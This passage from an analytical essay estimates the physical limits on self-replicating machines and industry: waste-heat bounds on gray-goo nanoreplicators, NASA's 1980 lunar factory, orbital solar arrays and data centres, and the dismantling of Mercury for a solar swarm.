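Like Nachtrieb and Smith's boiling-point calculation, the formula gives the temperature that the planet would eventually reach, but the replicators might finish long before then. Warming the whole atmosphere by one degree takes about 5 × 10²¹ joules, so even if all the heat from consuming the living world stayed in the air, the average warming would be about 20°C. If they released only 10 MJ/kg, the total would be about 10²² joules, enough to warm the air by about 2°C, so they would stay below a 4°C limit however fast they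 worked.

Freitas anticipated part of this objection. He calculated that the oceans and land could absorb 10²³ joules with a rise of only about 0.01°C, but argued that the heat could not spread fast enough for this to happen. Air conducts heat poorly, and a layer of still air about a centimetre thick often clings to the ground and to leaves. He estimated that the temperature difference across this layer would be about 4°C if the machines finished in six months and about 7,000°C if they finished in three hours.

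He is right that local cooling limits the speed, but it would allow the process to finish in less than 20 months. Spread over all the land, 10²³ joules comes to 670 MJ per square metre. On a sunny summer day, the ground already sheds several hundred watts per square metre through wind, evaporation and radiation. If it could shed another 500 watts per square metre day and night, the heat would be gone in about two weeks.

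### Objections from the first readers

The programmer Hal Finney (2000), in *Freitas on Gray Goo*, objected that 100 MJ/kg is too pessimistic. Freitas's slowest scenario assumes machines that keep their heat output low, and Finney pointed out that Drexler's figure is for systems not designed to limit it. He thought 10 MJ/kg, "modestly better" than plants, would shorten the seven months to about three weeks.

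The comparison with plants is weak, but Finney's arithmetic is right, because the time is proportional to the energy wasted per kilogram. Freitas's paper does not rule out 10 MJ/kg.

Bradbury (2000), who had commented on drafts of the paper, replied that efficient machines would have to be slow, because saving energy means running each step almost reversibly. He knew of no evidence that a machine could do this quickly. Similarly, Freitas reports Merkle's suggestion that nearly reversible computers could use at least a hundred times less energy per operation but would have a slower clock.

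Bradbury is probably right about the trade-off, but that trade-off does little to support the 20-month figure. Once heat limits growth, a machine that takes ten times as long to copy itself but wastes a tenth as much energy will multiply faster than the quicker machine. The slower copying would matter only if each copy took days or weeks.

The heat a fast replicator releases depends mainly on its design, and basic thermodynamics does not settle how efficient it can be. England (2012), in *Statistical Physics of Self-Replication*, derived a minimum for this heat from the replicator's growth rate, its internal order and how long it lasts before falling apart. The minimum rises only with the logarithm of the growth rate, so copying ten times as fast adds about 10 zJ at room temperature. Even if that increase applied separately to every atom, it would be a hundredth of Drexler's irreversible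 figure. Kolchinsky (2024), in *Thermodynamic dissipation does not bound replicator growth and decay rates*, argues that no universal link of this kind exists, because growth and decay are separate physical processes.

Peter McCluskey (2000), replying on another mailing list, suggested ways around the heat limit. The machines could do their first steps in water at moderate temperatures and later steps at higher temperatures, so the average could exceed 373 K, though McCluskey did not expect this to change Freitas's results much. They could also pump heat from the places they were consuming to places they had already consumed. That would ease the local limit but not the limit for the whole planet, because moving heat across the surface does not send it to space.

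His strongest suggestion was that the machines might convert only a tenth of the material at first, which would cut both the early heat and the time needed by a factor of about ten.

In a second message, Finney questioned whether the machines would stay within a temperature limit at all. By Freitas's formula, the heat output that keeps the planet at 373 K is about 40 times the output that warms it by 4°C. The machines could increase their output that much in five or six doublings, which would take only minutes at 100 seconds each. Finney, whose rougher estimate was a factor of 70, concluded that the planet would heat up just as quickly. However, the air would take much longer to warm, because even at the higher output its average temperature would rise by only about 6°C a day. Heating it to 373 K would take more than four times the energy in all living things.

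Freitas is therefore right about how exponential growth ends but wrong about how long the process takes. With irreversible chemistry, it would probably take from a couple of weeks to several months, depending on how much warming the machines could tolerate. More efficient machines could finish sooner.

### A limit on working nanorobots

The heat ceiling would also apply to useful microscopic machines and to permanent ones. In *Nanomedicine*, Freitas takes 1,000 TW as a fairly generous limit on the heat that people could release without badly disturbing the climate. This is between the 660 TW that would warm the Earth by one degree with feedbacks and the 1,700 TW that would do so without them.

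Freitas assumes that working nanorobots release about 10 million watts per cubic metre. At that rate, about 100 million cubic metres of them, or 10¹¹ kg, could run at once worldwide. That is 10 kg for each of ten billion people, drawing 100 kilowatts per person. Stored machines would not count towards the limit, because they release no heat.

He thinks that engineering the planet could not raise this limit much. Even removing all the greenhouse gases, which would destroy the present ecology, would raise it by at most a factor of 10 to 20, or about four doublings. He also rejects orbital sunshades because he thinks they would devastate photosynthesis. That objection seems too strong for a limit of this size, since offsetting 1,000 TW would require blocking less than 1% of sunlight.

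These machines would draw about 10,000 watts per kilogram. If building them takes 100 MJ/kg, they would use that much energy in less than three hours, compared with the 810 days calculated earlier for humanoid robots. Small machines that draw this much power per kilogram can therefore reproduce quickly, but they reach the heat ceiling at a tiny total mass.

### Microscopic machines that run on sunlight

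To last, an industry of microscopic machines would have to collect its own energy instead of burning what plants had stored, so it would again face an energy payback time. Binder argues in *The AI industrial explosion part 4* that the machines would still need weeks to double if they had to store power overnight and send it across a country, but perhaps only several days if they did all their work where they collected the sunlight.

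Without batteries and power lines, the thickness of the solar collector would limit how short the energy payback time could be. A diamond-like film ten micrometres thick would weigh about 35 grams per square metre and, at 100 MJ/kg, take 3.5 MJ per square metre to build. At the 40 watts per square metre that Binder assumes for his panels, it would collect that much energy in about a day. The film would add heat to the planet only by being darker than the ground it covered, so in most places a shortage of sunlit ground would slow its growth well before waste heat did.

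## Growth on the Moon, in orbit and at Mercury

Waste heat limits industry on Earth because the planet can radiate it only from a surface of fixed size. Industry in space could build as much radiating surface as it needed and keep its solar collectors in constant sunlight. But it would have to make the collectors from the rock of some moon, planet or asteroid and lift them out of that body's gravity.

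### Shedding heat in a vacuum

A vacuum has no air or water to carry heat away, so a machine in space cools only by radiation. By the Stefan–Boltzmann law, a black surface radiates 459 W/m² at 300 K (27°C) and 1,450 W/m² at 400 K. A factory that used 1 GW would need 2.2 square kilometres of radiating surface at 300 K, or 0.7 square kilometres at 400 K. A flat panel with both faces open to space would need half that area.

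Real radiators do somewhat worse. In *Orbital Data Centers*, a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) estimates that a radiator at 350 K sheds 651 W/m², about three-quarters of the ideal. Radiators near the Earth also absorb some heat from the planet and the Sun. In Turyshev's main example, a data centre that delivers 1 MW to its computers needs 2,500 square metres of radiator and 5,640 square metres of solar panels. Hotter radiators could be smaller, but hotter chips leak more current and wear out sooner, according to *Operations, Maintenance, and Industrial Scaling of MW-Class Orbital Data Centers* (2026).

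A solar panel can also serve as its own radiator. *Revolutionizing Wireless Communications with Space Data Centers* (2026) suggests building radiators into the shaded backs of the panels. Near the Earth, a flat panel that absorbed 95% of the sunlight and used all its electricity on the spot would settle at about 54°C if both faces radiated freely. Adding more panels would not raise this temperature, provided they did not block each other's view of space. Removing heat therefore adds to the mass of an industry in orbit but does not limit its total power.

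### NASA's lunar factory

The most detailed plan for a self-reproducing industry off the Earth still comes from NASA's 1980 summer study. Its 100-tonne seed is 120 metres across. Robots melt the lunar soil into a floor of basalt slabs and dig more soil from a pit around the edge. Chemical plants then dissolve the soil in hydrofluoric acid to extract its elements, and other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts. The factory grows outwards under a canopy of solar cells.

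The seed factory would make 100 tonnes of its own components in a year. Freitas and Zachary (1981), who describe the design, chose one year as a trial value and then estimated the machines and power needed to achieve it. They put the power at 1.7 MW, or 540 MJ for each kilogram the factory builds, which is about six times the energy embodied in a kilogram of a small industrial robot arm. The factory needs so much because it starts from poor ore. According to *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, an appendix to the study, it would process 40 kg of soil for each kilogram of product, so it has 13 MJ per kilogram of soil.

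The power estimate ranges from 0.47 to 11.5 MW, mostly because the chemical plant could need anywhere from 455 kW to 10.9 MW. The study favours the low end because dissolving soil in acid takes less energy than melting it. *LMF Solar Canopy Power Supply*, another appendix, gives the canopy a mass of 22 tonnes for 1.7 MW. At 11.5 MW its mass would be about 150 tonnes, more than the whole seed, and the factory could not copy itself in a year.

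Night on the Moon lasts about two weeks. The designers listed ways to store power or beam it down from orbit but did not work out any of them, so the factory would shut down every night and take two calendar years to do a year's work. Freitas and Zachary left these shutdowns out of their growth projections. They assumed that each new machine starts contributing as soon as it is finished, so output rises to a million tonnes a year after ten years and 4 billion after 18. This growth rate of 1 per year is the simple bound for a payback time of one year with no lag. With the shutdowns, reaching those outputs would take 20 and 36 years.

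A factory of the larger size would equal 40 million seeds. It would need 68 TW in daylight and a canopy of about 450,000 square kilometres, just over 1% of the Moon's surface, so there would be enough space and sunlight for it.

### Scarce elements

Scarce elements are a bigger obstacle. NASA's *Replicating Systems Concepts* (1982), the chapter of the study on self-reproduction, calculates how much lunar soil a factory would have to process for each kilogram it built. The answer depends on how many elements it uses:

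| Materials the factory must supply | Number of elements | Soil per kilogram of product (kg) |
|---|---|---|
| The lunar factory's own short list | 18 | 45 |
| Average non-fuel materials used by Americans | 28 | 1,631 |
| Everything used by US industry | 84 | 2,984 |

A factory that used all 84 elements would need about 10,700 MJ per kilogram of product if processing took 3.6 MJ per kilogram of soil, the lowest figure for the chemical plant. At the planned power, the factory would take 20 working years to copy itself. The appendix on chemical processing gives 100 to 1,000 years for such a factory.

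The factory would have little hydrogen to spare. A tonne of lunar soil contains about 50 grams of hydrogen, so the factory could collect 200 kg a year. The planned acids, water and ammonia would use 95% of it, leaving 5% for leaks. Freitas and Merkle note that the design also includes a 7-tonne chip plant, which earlier plans for lunar industry had left on Earth.

The factory could get more than 90% of its materials by processing only 2 to 14 kg of soil per kilogram of product. NASA therefore suggests importing the last 5 to 10% from Earth as "vitamin parts", such as chips and bearings. This works well for the first few copies, but a factory that made a million tonnes of its own parts a year would need to import 50,000 to 100,000 tonnes a year, so its growth would depend on rocket deliveries from Earth.

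A smaller plan relied on this kind of help. The Space Studies Institute's *1980 Solar Power Satellite Program Review* (1980) describes a 37-tonne lunar installation whose machine shop would copy the main equipment in 90 days. In that time, its chemical plant would yield 23 tonnes of aluminium, iron and silicon, too little to copy the whole installation in those materials, so the 90 days is a doubling time for only part of an industry.

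### Solar arrays and data centres in orbit

Recent plans for orbit come mostly from companies that want to run computers there. The public proposals Turyshev lists include Google's Suncatcher study and a SpaceX filing with the US communications regulator. These data centres would not reproduce themselves, but their designs show how much mass it takes to supply a watt of power in space.

Propellant use is the best guide to the energy needed to launch that mass. *Modeling energy requirements for oxygen production on the Moon* (Leger, Ghaffari-Tabrizi and colleagues, 2025) gives a rule of thumb that a rocket from Earth burns about 25 kg of propellant for each kilogram it delivers to a point between the Earth and the Moon. In practice, reaching low orbit takes a similar amount. In a rocket that burns methane, about 5 kg of this is fuel, which releases roughly 250 MJ. Each kilogram of payload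 gains only about 33 MJ in reaching low orbit. An industry without natural gas would have to make the methane with electricity, which would take perhaps 500 MJ.

The table turns these figures into days of output, using Turyshev's masses and leaving out the energy needed to make the hardware.

| Equipment | Mass per kilowatt (kg) | Days to repay launch fuel (natural gas) | Days to repay launch fuel (made with electricity) |
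|---|---|---|---|
| Solar array, 165 W/kg | 6 | 18 | 35 |
| Solar array, 100 W/kg | 10 | 29 | 58 |
| Solar array, 30 W/kg | 33 | 96 | 193 |
| Array, batteries and radiators | 29 | 85 | 170 |
| Complete data centre | 34–59 | 98–171 | 197–341 |

Making the cells adds little to the energy payback time of an array launched into space. In steady sunlight above the atmosphere, a silicon panel would deliver about 270 W/m², eight times the average at a good site on the ground. A square metre of ordinary silicon cells takes about 230 MJ to make and would generate that much energy in ten days. Lifting a lightweight array takes several times as much energy as making its cells, but its total payback time could be much shorter than the 225 days of a solar farm on the ground.

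Estimates of carbon emissions partly support this. *Dirty Bits in Low-Earth Orbit* (2025) compares identical systems designed for five-year missions. The solar arrays alone cause 14.0 grams of carbon dioxide equivalent per kilowatt-hour on Earth, 7.5 grams in orbit if launched on a Falcon 9, and 6.3 grams if launched on the larger Starship. But the energy supply as a whole causes 34.0 grams on Earth and 52.1 to 66.3 grams in orbit. If energy use follows the same pattern, the rest of the energy supply equipment can cancel the array's advantage in orbit.

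That equipment includes batteries, because a satellite in an ordinary low orbit enters the Earth's shadow about every hour and a half. The study of megawatt-scale data centres calculates that 1 MW of computing needs 4.9 to 9.7 tonnes of batteries, not counting spares. A satellite can avoid most of the darkness by following the line between day and night, but only a limited band of orbits does this.

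The number of launches is a bigger obstacle than the energy they use. Supplying 20 TW from orbit at 40 kg per kilowatt would mean lifting 800 million tonnes, or 8 million flights of 100 tonnes each. The rockets would burn about 200 EJ of fuel, a third of the energy the world uses in a year. Such plans would be too expensive long before they reached that scale. Turyshev calculates that an orbital data centre at 40 kg per kilowatt could compete with one on the ground only if launching and building it cost $250 to $1,000 per kilogram in total. A Falcon 9 launch alone now costs 3.4 to 13.5 times as much per kilogram.

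Sending the power to the ground would also bring back the Earth's heat limit. A microwave beam adds energy that the planet would not otherwise have absorbed, so each watt people use adds at least a watt of heat, about as much as a watt from solar panels in an ordinary desert.

### Launching from the Moon

The Moon's weaker gravity may save little energy if payloads are launched by rocket. According to Leger and colleagues, a rocket from the Moon needs only about 4 kg of propellant per kilogram of payload, of which at least 3.2 kg is oxygen. They calculate that extracting a kilogram of liquid oxygen from soil rich in the mineral ilmenite takes 24.3 kilowatt-hours, or 87 MJ. The oxygen alone would therefore take about 280 MJ per kilogram of payload, roughly the energy content of the methane burned per kilogram launched from Earth.

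An electromagnetic launcher, often called a mass driver, avoids the propellant. Escaping the Moon takes 2.8 MJ/kg, or 5.6 MJ/kg if half the electricity is lost. L5 News' *Off Planet Industry* describes a design for an orbital factory that would turn lunar material into one 10 GW solar power satellite a year. The satellite weighs roughly 100,000 tonnes, or 100 W/kg, so it would take 16 hours to generate the energy used to launch its materials. Making it at the lunar factory's 540 MJ/kg would take another two months of output. With a mass driver, launch energy would hardly affect the growth rate, and the energy needed to extract and shape the materials would matter most.

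### Taking Mercury apart

Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, a paper on how easily a civilisation could spread between galaxies, carry this idea much further. They consider dismantling Mercury and turning it into a swarm of collectors around the Sun. Each batch of collectors beams power back to Mercury, where launchers use it to lift material for the next batch. Their main assumptions are:

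| Quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| First power supply | 1 square kilometre of panels on Mercury |
| Share of sunlight that reaches Mercury as usable energy | one-third |
| Energy to lift a kilogram off the planet | 9 MJ |
| Share of the energy used for lifting | one-tenth |
| Share of Mercury's material suitable for collectors | half |
| Mass of collector | 3.92 kg/m² |
| Time to turn material into working collectors | 5 years |

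With these figures, dismantling all of Mercury would take 31 years and 85 days, and most of the mass would leave in the last four years. The collectors would then supply about 1.3 × 10²⁶ watts, more than 42 doublings above present world power use.

The assumptions imply an energy payback time of less than three days. Each square metre of collector requires 7.8 kg of rock at 90 MJ/kg, or about 710 MJ, which is close to the energy embodied in a square metre of solar farm on Earth. But sunlight at Mercury carries 9,000 W/m², so each square metre of collector delivers 3,000 watts. The swarm would double every two days if there were no delay. With the five-year delay, the lag equation gives a doubling time of about eight months, and shortening the delay to one year would reduce this to about ten weeks.

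Armstrong and Sandberg argue that the details hardly matter as long as each round of collectors can power the next. That is true of the payback time, but their model leaves out the heat released on Mercury. The blogger thequantummilkman, in *Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, calculates how fast the work could go if every joule used for lifting also released a joule of heat at the surface. Lifting the whole planet takes 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, and Mercury can radiate only so much heat at a given temperature:

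| Surface temperature | What happens there | Time to lift the whole planet |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 K | Rock stays solid | 13,600 years |
| 2,000 K | Rock and iron begin to melt | 850 years |
| 3,000 K | Iron and rock boil | 170 years |
| 4,000 K | The most heat-resistant solids melt | 53 years |

Lifting most of the planet in four years would heat the surface to about 7,600 K, hotter than the surface of the Sun, which rules out the 31-year schedule. As with microscopic replicators on Earth, growth would stop being exponential once the surface reached the highest temperature the machines could stand. If nine-tenths of the energy became heat on the planet, as it could under Armstrong and Sandberg's assumptions, lifting the material would take nine times as long. Processing the material in orbit would avoid most of that extra heat.

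*Against Planet-Eating Nanoreplicators*, another online post, argues that such a swarm would take centuries at least, and more likely many millennia. It estimates that breaking rock into its elements takes about 10 MJ/kg. At that rate, machines using only the sunlight that falls on Mercury would need over 600,000 years to break up the planet, so the collectors have to be in space. The post also argues that no single design of machine could consume a whole planet, because the mix of elements varies from place to place. Transport could solve this, but it would require roads, trucks and factories as well as tiny machines.

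Both criticisms apply to removing the whole planet, which a swarm may not require. Armstrong and Sandberg describe the likely collector as an iron film about a thousandth of a millimetre thick, held by stiffer struts. The film alone would weigh about 8 grams per square metre. If the whole collector, struts included, weighed 40 grams per square metre, the swarm would need only about 1% of Mercury. Lifting that much would take 14 years with the surface at 2,000 K, or about 230 years at 1,000 K. thequantummilkman also suggests moving on to asteroids, which have weak gravity and far more surface for their mass. Their total mass is less than 1% of Mercury's, so this would also require very light collectors.

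### Which limits remain

The Earth's limit on waste heat does not apply to power used in space. Industry in a well-chosen orbit also avoids night, but industry on most of the Moon does not. Waste heat becomes a limit again wherever an industry concentrates its work on one body, as the launchers on Mercury would. Elsewhere, industry must still build radiators, and their mass lengthens the energy payback time.

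Energy payback times still limit growth, but strong, steady sunlight can shorten them to weeks or even days. Delays then become the main limit on growth, and they are likely to be longer in space because parts and materials must travel between the mine, the factory and the collector's orbit.

Lifting mass takes additional energy, a lot with rockets and little with mass drivers, though nobody has yet built a mass driver on another world. Scarce elements could slow growth more than lifting mass by either method, since the Moon has very little of the hydrogen, carbon and copper that are easy to get on Earth. A factory there must do without most of these elements, process far more rock or wait for deliveries from Earth.
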